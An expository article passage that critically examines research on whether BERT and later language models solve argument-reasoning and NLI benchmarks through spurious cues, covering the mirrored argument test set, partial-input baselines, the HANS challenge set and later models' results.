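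BERT can't have scored 77% just by looking for the word "not", though popular accounts of this research often give that impression. If cues explain the score, there must be many of them, and BERT must have learned when to use each one. Niven and Kao did find others, including "is", "do", "are" and phrases such as "will not", though the single words were less productive overall than "not". Among the items that were easy for each model, BERT relied on "not" less often than two simpler models did, so it had apparently learned to disregard the word in some contexts. Niven and Kao counted only single words and pairs of words, and didn't calculate how accurate a classifier could be using all these cues together.

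### Removing the claim and the reason

A partial-input test, which removes part of a model's input, can detect reliance on cues without listing them. *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Niven and Kao, 2018), which described their own entry to the competition a year earlier, reported a test that left out the claim. Their system, which predated BERT, averaged 64.4% with the claim and 60.6% without it. It therefore kept almost three quarters of its lead over guessing without access to the claim the argument was meant to support.

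For BERT they went further and also trained it on the warrants alone, much as Poliak and colleagues had trained classifiers on hypotheses alone. They ran each version 20 times:

| Input | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 67.1% | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 65.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2% | 50.3% | 73.2% |

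Given only the warrants, BERT reached 71.2% accuracy in its best run. No one can tell whether "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" is the missing assumption of an argument without knowing the argument. Two simpler models scored about the same on the warrants alone as on the full items. One, which represents each text as an unordered collection of word vectors, averaged 56.7% on the warrants and 56.4% on the full items. The other scored 55.0% on the warrants and 55.2% on the full items.

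Heinzerling compared BERT to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was reacting to involuntary signals from its handler. He also objected to calling these tests "probing experiments", since they don't involve training a probe on BERT's vectors.

The result for warrants alone doesn't show what BERT was using. The correct warrants might be true more often than the alternatives, because the commenters believed their own assumptions and the workers had to invent the opposite ones. A well-read person who saw only "Russia has the same objectives of the US" and "Russia has the opposite objectives of the US" might pick the second, which is correct. BERT may have done some of this too, which would involve knowledge about the world rather than word counts, but still not understanding an argument.

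### Do cues account for all of BERT's score?

Niven and Kao claim that spurious cues "entirely" account for BERT's 77% accuracy. They support this by adding up differences between best runs. Given only the warrants, BERT's best run reaches 71.2%. Adding the reason raises the maximum by 3.8 points, and adding the claim instead raises it by 2.0 points. The three figures add up to 77.0%.

The sum is much weaker evidence than its neatness suggests. With 444 test items, a score of 77% has a standard error of

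$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{444}} \approx 0.020$$

or 2 points. The gain from the claim is therefore no larger than the standard error of a single score, and it amounts to nine items. Each figure is also the highest of 20, and the maximum of a set of runs depends heavily on luck.

There is also no reason to expect the gains to add up. The run with the reason and the run with the claim may have improved on the same items, and the sum would then count those items twice. Adding the reason lowers the median by 10.1 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17.2, so the same sum using medians predicts 40.2% for the full input, 31 points below the actual median.

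Failed training runs explain at least part of this. BERT sometimes fails to learn when fine-tuned on a small dataset, and 5 of the 20 runs on full items ended up close to chance. The other 15 averaged 71.6%. The median of 50.3% for claim and warrants suggests that about half of those runs failed too, so using medians for the sum is no fairer than using maximums.

Niven and Kao are also wrong to assume that leaving out only the claim or only the reason makes the task impossible. Workers had agreed that every reason in the dataset favoured its claim, so the claim is often easy to guess from the reason. Someone who reads that people can choose not to use Google can tell which side the writer is on. In their earlier paper, Niven and Kao described a commenter who looks forward to reading the comments under articles. The candidate warrants are that comment sections are a "welcome distraction" from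 work and that they "always distract me" from it. The first matches the commenter's mood, and noticing this takes some understanding of the reason. Some of the 3.8 points gained from adding the reason could therefore come from comprehension.

A safer conclusion is that warrants alone account for about four fifths of BERT's lead over guessing. This holds for the best runs (21.2 of 27.0 points) and for the medians (17.5 of 21.2). The partial-input tests can't show whether the remaining fifth comes from more complicated cues or from following the argument.

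### The mirrored test set

The way Habernal and colleagues constructed the dataset makes a better test possible. Because the alternative warrant supports the opposite claim, negating the claim makes the alternative the correct answer. In shortened form, this is what happens to the Google item:

| Part | Original | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | It is one |
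| Reason | People can avoid Google | Unchanged |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines don't lead back to Google | They all do |
| Alternative warrant | They all do | They don't |

Habernal and colleagues had suggested doubling the test set like this in their report on the competition. Niven and Kao did so, which gave them 888 test items. The dataset already contained the opposite of most claims, and a native English speaker negated the rest.

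A classifier that ignores the claim must score exactly 50% on these items. Let $w_i$ be the correct warrant of original item $i$ and $a_i$ the alternative. The classifier's choice $g_i$ depends only on the reason and the two warrants, which are the same in the original and the copy, so it chooses the same warrant both times. That choice is correct in the original if $g_i = w_i$ and correct in the copy if $g_i = a_i$. Exactly one of these is true, so each pair contributes one correct answer:

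$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[g_i = w_i] + \mathbb{1}[g_i = a_i]\Big) = \frac{n}{2n} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The proof holds however the classifier chooses, whether it uses the word "not", many subtler cues, or accurate knowledge of which warrants are true. A classifier that scores 77% on the original items scores 23% on the copies.

In Niven and Kao's experiment, BERT averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test set, and its best run of 20 scored 53.3%. If 20 people answered 888 such questions by flipping coins, the best score would probably be about 53%. The versions of BERT that were not given the claim never scored above 50.2%, which is two more correct answers than the proof's maximum of 50%. Small differences in wording between an original and its copy could explain those two extra answers.

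These figures also give a rough idea of how much comprehension the full-input classifier could have had. Suppose that it follows the argument in a share $u$ of the pairs, getting both items right, and ignores the claim in the others, getting one item right. Its accuracy is then

$$u + \frac{1-u}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}$$

The mean of 50.4% corresponds to a $u$ of 0.8%, and the best run's 53.3% to 6.6%. Pairs in which BERT got both items wrong could hide some real successes, but there is little sign of any. This is much stronger evidence than the sum of best runs that BERT wasn't following the arguments.

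The weakness wasn't specific to BERT. In *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) reran the winning system from the 2018 competition, which scored 71.4% on the original test set and 50.0% on the mirrored one.

### Training on mirrored items

Niven and Kao describe two versions of the experiment. In the first, the models trained on the original items, and all of them did worse than guessing on the mirrored data. Niven and Kao attribute this to overfitting the cues in the original training set. In the second, the models trained from scratch on mirrored training and validation items, in which "not" appears equally often in correct and wrong warrants. BERT's mean of 50.4% and maximum of 53.3% come from this second version.

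A classifier that relied only on cues in the warrants would get exactly 50% on the full mirrored test set. The scores below chance in the first version therefore mean that either the models were tested only on the mirrored copies, where cues that work on the originals point to the wrong answer, or they had also learned cues that involve the claim.

The Google item shows how a cue that connects the claim with the warrant could work. A classifier could pick the warrant containing "not" if the claim contains "not", and the other warrant if it doesn't. This rule gets both the original item and its mirrored copy right without using any information about search engines. On the item about opting out of being indexed, it gets both versions wrong. If items like the Google one are more common, the rule scores above 50%.

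The proof still holds, because this rule doesn't ignore the claim. Mirroring removes the advantage of every cue that lies in the warrants or the reason alone, but it can leave cues that depend on the claim. A score of 50% on the mirrored test set is therefore good evidence against comprehension, but a score of 60%, for example, would be poor evidence for it unless someone had also checked for cues that depend on the claim.

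Models older than BERT had also failed to learn from opposite claims. When Habernal and colleagues added items with opposite claims to their own models' training data, the models did no better than guessing. The researchers thought this was probably because the models couldn't pick up the difference between a claim and its negation, which contain almost the same words.

Niven and Kao recommended that everyone switch to the mirrored data, but not everyone has. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 46 argumentation tasks for large language models, lists the original dataset as the source of its warrant-identification task. The risk of models learning the dataset's cues is smaller there, because they are prompted instead of fine-tuned on the 1,210 training items. A model that simply preferred warrants with "not" would gain only about 1.5 points on the original test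 set. But without the mirrored copies, a high score still can't show that the model took the claim into account.

### What BERT failed to learn

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is close to true of their fine-tuned classifiers. They couldn't distinguish the warrant for a claim from the warrant for its negation, whether they were trained on the original items or on mirrored ones.

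The experiment can't show whether the pretrained model contained information that could help with arguments but went unused. Participants in the human study could read what the task was, but BERT had to learn it from 1,210 labelled examples. Choosing the warrant with "not" got 60% of those examples right. Mirroring the training set makes that rule useless, but it adds no new arguments to learn from.

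Some of the training examples were also faulty. In *Issues with the Training Data* (mill5970, 2017), on the competition's online forum, a participant asked about an item claiming that unpaid internships exploit students because interns are replacing employees. The dataset marked "that harms the company's bottom line" as the correct warrant. Habernal agreed that it should have been "that helps the company's bottom line", and said he had mostly checked the validation and test items by hand, not the training items. Another participant found a pair of warrants that differed only in saying that workers "will" or "can" speak freely on their own time. Habernal corrected the items that people reported, but nobody has published an estimate of how many similar ones remained. Such items would penalize correct reasoning during training, but a classifier that counted words would process them like any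 others.

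## What stronger models did on the corrected argument data

The competition winner wasn't the only older system to fail on the mirrored items. Rodrigues and colleagues reran six of the 21 entries, five of them neural networks and the last a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier:

| System | Rank in the competition | Original test set | Mirrored test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIST | 1 | 71.4% | 50.0% |
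| BLCU_NLP | 2 | 64.2% | 46.6% |
| ECNU | 3 | 58.3% | 49.8% |
| NLITrans | 4 | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| SNU_IDS | 12 | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| TakeLab | 16 | 54.1% | 52.3% |

The exception is NLITrans, Niven and Kao's own entry. It got about 49 more of the 888 items right than a classifier that ignores the claim would, so it must have made some use of the claim. It was trained on MultiNLI first, which might have taught it something about negated sentences. But GIST was also trained on NLI data, and that didn't help it here.

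### RoBERTa scores 81.5%

*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) tested five newer models on the mirrored data. RoBERTa-Large averaged 81.5% over five runs. T5-Large, a model that reads a text and writes an answer, averaged 74.3%, and GPT2-Medium averaged 54.0%. RoBERTa's score is slightly above the 79.8% that people averaged on the original items, but below the 90.9% averaged by people trained in reasoning. Branco and colleagues found no 13-word sequences from the argument test set in the models' pretraining texts, so memorization is unlikely to explain the scores.

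RoBERTa and BERT had trained on different items, so their scores don't show that RoBERTa could follow arguments and BERT couldn't. In a correction to their paper, Niven and Kao explain that BERT's average of 50.4% on the mirrored test set came from training on the original items, along with copies that only reversed the order of the two warrants, and not on mirrored items as they had first reported. The 50.4% is therefore no evidence about what BERT can learn from mirrored items. Niven and Kao add that training on mirrored items does produce scores above chance, which they attribute to patterns that connect claims with warrants.

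Branco and colleagues must have trained RoBERTa on mirrored items, the procedure that the correction warns about. They list 2,420 training items, twice the original number, which would fit either mirrored items or originals with the warrants reordered. But their word counts show that the warrant containing "not" is correct exactly half the time in their data, compared with 65% of the time in the original training items. Reordering the warrants would not change the original 65%.

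Mirroring can make a cue that connects claim and warrant easier to learn, because it stops the simpler rule of always choosing the warrant with "not" from working, and that rule would otherwise compete with the cue during training. One such cue is to pick the warrant with "not" only when the claim has one too. This usually gets an item and its mirrored copy both right or both wrong, so its success rate stays about the same.

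### Leaving out the reason

Branco and colleagues also retrained the models on parts of the input. The full-input scores here are those of the best runs:

| Input | RoBERTa-Large | COMET(BART) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Claim and warrants | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claim and reason | 50.0% | 50.0% |

COMET(BART) is a text generator with extra training on a database of everyday knowledge. The models could only have scored 50% on two of the three partial inputs, since one leaves out the claim and the other leaves out the warrants. When given just the claim and warrants, RoBERTa keeps 86% of its lead over guessing and COMET(BART) keeps 96%. Both did nearly as well without the reason that the warrant is supposed to connect to the claim.

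Branco and colleagues took this as a strong sign of shortcuts and used Niven and Kao's measures to look for the cues behind them. Every word and two-word phrase they list for the argument data has a productivity of 0.5, no better than guessing. But this search couldn't have found any such cues, because mirroring guarantees that figure for every word in the warrants, and cues that depend on the claim don't show up in these counts.

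Such cues may well remain. But if RoBERTa only matched "not" in the claim with "not" in the warrant, that rule would have to be very reliable to explain its 78.5% accuracy. Niven and Kao found that only one of the two warrants contains "not" in 77% of the test items. If RoBERTa followed the rule on those items and guessed on the rest, the rule would have to be right about 87% of the time. RoBERTa probably used a mixture of cues, or something other than cues. Branco and colleagues suggest it may have used combinations of words in particular positions, or patterns in its vectors that correspond to no particular word.

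### Matching by sense

A more charitable explanation is that a person could often choose the right warrant without the reason too. For example, one claim in the dataset is that foreign language classes should be mandatory in college. The two possible warrants are that "this applies to every job" and that it doesn't. "This" refers to the missing reason, that employers reward language skills. Someone who hadn't seen the reason would still guess that "applies to every job" goes with making the classes mandatory. Similarly, someone given only the claim that declawing should be illegal would guess that the right warrant is that most house cats face enemies.

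The rule about "not" gives the same answers. Neither these two claims nor their correct warrants contain the word, while the Google claim and its correct warrant both do. A high score on items like these can't show whether a classifier matched the claim and warrant by their meaning or by their use of "not". Branco and colleagues didn't test how well people do with only the claim and warrants, which would at least show how much of the 78.5% someone could get by understanding them.

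Another of their experiments gives some support to the charitable explanation. They trained RoBERTa only on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz about everyday knowledge, then tested it on the mirrored argument items, where it scored 62.7%. Training on school science questions or practical household problems instead gave 58.9% and 59.7%. These classifiers had never seen the argument training set, so they couldn't have learned its cues, but they all beat the 50% that a classifier would score if it ignored the claim. They may still have had a general preference for pairs of sentences with matching negation. But RoBERTa seems to have already had some ability to connect claims with warrants before it was trained on the arguments. That training added about 20 points, through cues, practice at the task or both.

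Whichever explanation is right, the mirrored data doesn't test whether a classifier needs the reason. It pairs each reason with two opposite claims, so a classifier needs the claim to score above 50%. Testing the reason in the same way would require pairing each claim with two opposite reasons. Suppose the claim is that you should go to the beach, and the warrants are that you like crowds and that you dislike them. The correct warrant is that you dislike crowds if the reason is that the beach will be empty, and that you like them if the reason is that it will be packed. A classifier that ignored the reason would score exactly 50% on such pairs, by the same proof as for the claim.

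### The same tests on other tasks

Branco and colleagues ran similar tests on three other datasets: PIQA, which asks for the better way to achieve a practical goal, ARC, which consists of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA. These are the figures for RoBERTa:

| Task | Guessing | Full input | Without the reason, goal or question | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 50% | 83.1% | 78.5% | 47.6% |
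| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 30.6% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 21.8% | 53.6% |

On PIQA, RoBERTa chose the better of two solutions 73.5% of the time without seeing the goal they were meant to achieve. Nobody had mirrored this dataset, so searching it for cues was a fair test, and the search found very little. The most productive of the common words and phrases, "on the", points to the correct solution 54% of the time and applies to 3% of the items. As with the arguments, some of the success without the goal may reflect comprehension. For example, a reader can infer the goal of filtering water while camping from the correct solution, "coffee filters are a cheap and effective method to filter water when outdoors".

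ARC and CommonsenseQA look much better, because RoBERTa does little better than chance on them when given only the answers. But COMET(BART) scored 34.4% on ARC the same way, well above chance, so the result of this test can depend on the model used.

The last column comes from TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier gets the answer wrong. Changing "ability" to "capacity" in one of the wrong answers to a science question made RoBERTa stop choosing the correct one. Branco and colleagues see the large drops in accuracy as further evidence of shortcuts. The drops do show that the classifiers are brittle, but a program that searches for failures finds many more than ordinary rewording would cause. Branco and colleagues also accepted less similar sentences than an earlier study had recommended, so some of the edits may have changed the meaning. The drops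 therefore don't help much in deciding how RoBERTa connects claims with warrants.

### What a partial-input test can prove

The results for the mirrored data show how a partial-input test can miss a cue. No test on the warrants alone could have detected a rule that matches them with the claim. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, had demonstrated this problem with artificial data. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis of an NLI dataset, and let the combination determine the label:

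| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so a classifier can't predict the label from either sentence alone. A classifier that sees both sentences can get every answer right by learning nine combinations of code words, without understanding either sentence.

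Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. They describe the 4.5-point gain as solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one case, the noun "camera" helped BERT correctly classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction. The most similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

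They call this an artifact because the extra noun appears useless to humans. That seems too strict. A child looking at a camera probably is smiling, and a person forced to guess could use that. In their other example, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys, which is also a reasonable guess. The artificial data are still enough to prove their main point, that a failed partial-input test shows only that the model tested found no useful pattern in the part of the input it saw.

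A successful partial-input test shows that part of the input contains enough information to reach a certain score, but a classifier given the full input may work differently. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their RoBERTa-base classifier scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They picked 300 test examples that were likely to contain cues, because either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a word-counting model had labelled them correctly. Then they rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

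For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A classifier that relied only on the hypothesis would still predict "contradiction".

RoBERTa usually changed its answer to match the new label. Its accuracy on the edited SNLI examples averaged 73%, compared with 16% for a word-counting model that also saw both sentences. On another 300 examples, from a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, the accuracies were about 76% and 24%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input results are "agnostic warning signs". Such results show that a classifier could be ignoring the rest of the input, but RoBERTa's answers on the edited examples show that it usually wasn't.

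The cues influenced the classifier too. Srikanth and Rudinger say that its accuracy consistently exceeded 70%, but it scored only 42% when they turned neutral examples into entailments. Crowdworkers' neutral hypotheses tend to add details and purposes, and RoBERTa may have kept treating these as signs of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them. The overall drop in accuracy from 91% to 73% also suggests that it relied on cues, although the labels of some edited examples were debatable. The second researcher, who labelled them without seeing the intended answer, agreed with the first on roughly 85% (calculated from their agreement statistic).

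Likewise, RoBERTa's 78.5% on the argument data without the reason doesn't prove that it doesn't use the reason when given one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same distinction to current models that judge why other AI systems failed. It tests whether a judge relies on a cue by moving the cue and leaving the error where it is.

### Large language models on the original items

For their benchmark ArgBench, Ajjour and colleagues gave the reason, the claim and some background on the debate to several large language models and asked them to choose the warrant. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers:

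| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-22b | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.549 |

Since the two answers should be about equally common, these figures are roughly comparable to accuracies. On that basis, Llama's best result is close to the 90.9% scored by people with extensive training in reasoning, and well above BERT's 77.0%. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than all three models and would probably do better.

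The low scores for step-by-step reasoning are weak evidence of how well the models understand arguments. Ajjour and colleagues limited the reasoning and answer together to 300 tokens. Qwen3-32b ran out of tokens on 78% of the items in the group of reasoning tasks that includes this one, and the researchers recorded a random answer in such cases.

These high scores are better evidence of comprehension than BERT's score was, because four examples are far too few to teach a model the dataset's statistical patterns. They don't settle the question, because Ajjour and colleagues used the original test set, where knowing which warrant is true may sometimes be enough to answer correctly. The items have also been public since 2018, so newer models may have seen them in pretraining.

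### Recognizing arguments in unfamiliar datasets

A more basic task is to decide whether a sentence is part of an argument at all. Researchers use BERT-type classifiers for this in political debates, scientific papers and online discussions. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested whether such classifiers still work on sentences from a different dataset. They took 1,700 sentences from each of 17 datasets, half of them arguments, and fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, which had extra pretraining meant to help it recognize arguments across topics. They trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on all 17.

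The best classifier reached an average macro F1 of 0.79 on the dataset it had trained on. On other datasets, 97% of the scores were below 0.79, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, which is about what guessing would give. RoBERTa's overall average of 0.57 was no better than BERT's 0.58, so its advantage on the mirrored warrants didn't carry over to this task. WRAP did best with 0.61.

To see what the classifiers were using, Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation and words such as "should", "because" and "therefore", which show how a sentence argues. This removed about half of each sentence and left mostly words that show its topic. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". BERT's average score across datasets fell only from 0.58 to 0.56, and RoBERTa's didn't fall at all. WRAP's fell the most,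 from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests that it had relied more on the deleted words.

One dataset shows that the classifiers can use these words when the labels depend on them. Arguments in that dataset had been identified by five expressions, such as "so", "if" and "but". The best score on it fell from 0.96 to 0.59 after the deletion. That classifier had learned a rule about the five expressions, and the rule was of little use on the other datasets.

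The paper's subtitle says that the models "learn datasets, not arguments". The deletions only partly support this, because content words can also convey an argument. A reader might recognize "increase routes people transport easily" as a proposal. The datasets also use different definitions of an argument. Most are labeled for claims, but in some any stance counts as a claim, and in others only a conclusion does. A classifier that learned one definition perfectly would score lower on data labeled with another, and Feger and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for some of the drop.

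More varied training data helped somewhat. When trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, BERT averaged 0.64 and RoBERTa 0.65. Deleting the function words now lowered each score by 0.03, so the classifiers apparently relied more on how a sentence expresses an argument. Both still scored well below the 0.79 that the best classifiers reached on datasets they had trained on.

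## Word overlap mistaken for entailment

Word overlap is another cue that depends on both texts of a pair, like a "not" that appears in both the claim and the warrant. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether BERT relies on this cue. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, meaning a set of test examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

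### Three heuristics

HANS targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that a classifier could use instead of working out what the sentences mean. In this table, each premise comes before its hypothesis:

| Heuristic | Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Right for | Wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. / The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. |
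| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. / Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. / The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. |

Every clause of a premise is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and every unbroken stretch contains only words from the premise. A classifier that always followed the lexical overlap heuristic would therefore get every pair in the last column wrong.

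### Support for the heuristics in MultiNLI

McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in MultiNLI to which each heuristic applies. The counts in each row include those in the row below:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap heuristic gives the correct label for 89% of the pairs it applies to. Applying the test that Gardner and colleagues proposed for single words gives a $z$ of about 58, and a $z$ of 5 is enough to flag a cue.

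Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can get these right by also learning to predict contradiction whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". The training set has 392,702 pairs, so a classifier that got all 128 wrong would lose only 0.03 percentage points of training accuracy.

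Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that the imbalance arose because crowdworkers reused the premise's words to save effort, as they also seem to have done for SNLI. Someone writing a false or uncertain statement has little reason to rearrange the same words.

### How McCoy and colleagues built HANS

They wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. Pairs for a broader heuristic never fall under a narrower one, so the scores for the three are separate.

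Two controls make the test fairer. A classifier could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it to any premise, so most HANS sentences describe people, such as doctors and judges, who could plausibly do any of the described actions to one another. The second control limits which verbs appear. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a classifier could hardly learn this if its training data only used "believed" with a noun as its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction they needed.

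HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it is often unclear whether a pair is neutral or a contradiction. Each label applies to half of the pairs, so a classifier that always predicts entailment scores 50%.

### BERT's results

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI, where it scored 84%. These are its accuracies on HANS:

| Heuristic | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
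|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT's scores in the right-hand column are far worse than guessing, so it was making a systematic mistake. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, which means it always accepted inferences such as "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators". It also accepted every passive pair, whether the hypothesis had the roles right or reversed, so its 100% on the correct passives doesn't show that it understood them.

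BERT did better on some other sentence types. It got 39% of the conjunctions right, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It got 49% right when the hypothesis was a clause under "if" or a similar word. But it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause of such a sentence, always concluding from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced. Three older models mostly scored close to zero on these types, so BERT probably made at least some use of word order.

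HANS alone can't prove that overlap causes the mistakes. All of its hypotheses consist of words from the premise, so BERT might have been reacting to something else that these short, artificial sentences have in common. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, provide the missing comparison. They also fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, but tested it on SNLI's human-written pairs, sorted by how many of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise:

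| Share of words also in the premise | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Some, but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The failure also occurs with ordinary sentences, but only when the hypothesis contains no new words. Changing "two men" to "two women" introduces a word that BERT can compare with the premise, and BERT handles such pairs fairly well. The 13.3% may be somewhat too low, since Rajaee and colleagues warn that some pairs of the rarer kinds in SNLI are mislabelled.

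They describe the bottom row as a reverse bias, in which BERT treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. That may be part of the explanation, but these entailments are also harder. One requires knowing that young people at a table playing poker are "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface".

### How people did

McCoy and colleagues tested 95 crowdworkers and three linguists on parts of HANS. The crowdworkers averaged 76% and the linguists 97%. Crowdworkers in an earlier study had scored 92% on MultiNLI pairs, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of the workers' errors may have come from rushing. They spent about nine seconds on each pair, and the researchers had excluded 105 other participants for missing at least one very easy control question.

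The workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise, getting 75% of the pairs right when it did and 77% when it didn't. BERT averaged 97% and 12%. If the workers had relied on word overlap, their scores would have shown a gap similar to BERT's.

The averages could still hide some use of the heuristics on particular sentences. In an older psychology experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. HANS contains sentences of this kind.

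### The same test on later models

BERT's weakness is easy to reproduce. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT ten times. Its accuracy averaged 84% on MultiNLI but 52% on HANS, where it predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava also got 52% on HANS with ordinary fine-tuning, and 64% with a method meant to reduce reliance on cues.

Small models from newer families do no better. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) trained small versions of DeBERTa-v3, a relative of BERT, and Qwen-2.5, a text generator, to imitate larger classifiers. Both scored about 82% on MultiNLI and 52% on HANS.

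Large chat models answer such questions without fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found big differences between them. On pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, GPT-4 scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequences and 80% for constituents. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 42%, 6% and 1%. It is more than 100 times the size of BERT-base, so size alone doesn't prevent the mistake. Both models are now old.

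### Retraining with examples like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs to MultiNLI's training set, about 8% of its original size. The pairs came from HANS's 30 templates, but none of the pairs were in HANS. BERT now scored 100% for all three heuristics and both labels, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that ignores word order still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

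BERT can therefore learn to tell these sentences apart, but it might have done so by memorizing the templates. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) warn about this kind of experiment in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They trained BERT on extra examples of sentences like "I baked him a cake", and found that it could handle complex sentences only after training on a wide variety of them.

To test for memorization, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing BERT on those six. For some constructions, they left out a template where the hypothesis follows and one where it doesn't at the same time:

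| Pair of templates left out of training | Hypothesis doesn't follow | Hypothesis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager...") | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clauses ("The actors that danced...") | 84% | 100% |
| Adverbs ("probably" / "certainly") | 84% | 96% |
| Clauses after verbs ("said that" / "remembered that") | 98% | 43% |
| Main clauses (next to "unless" / "although") | 17% | 97% |
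| Subordinate clauses (after "unless" / "because") | 100% | 3% |

The first three rows are real successes, because BERT could usually tell which hypotheses followed without having seen extra examples made from these templates. The added data did contain other sentences with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, such as "The artists avoided the actors that performed", but the hypotheses followed in all of them, so BERT saw no examples there of hypotheses to reject. In the last row, BERT scored 100% on "unless" but also rejected nearly every hypothesis after "because", even though "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails that the banker ran. The 100% alone therefore doesn't show that BERT could tell which hypotheses followed. BERT also scored 100% on subject-object swaps when they were left out of the added data, but they have no entailed counterpart to check that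 score against.

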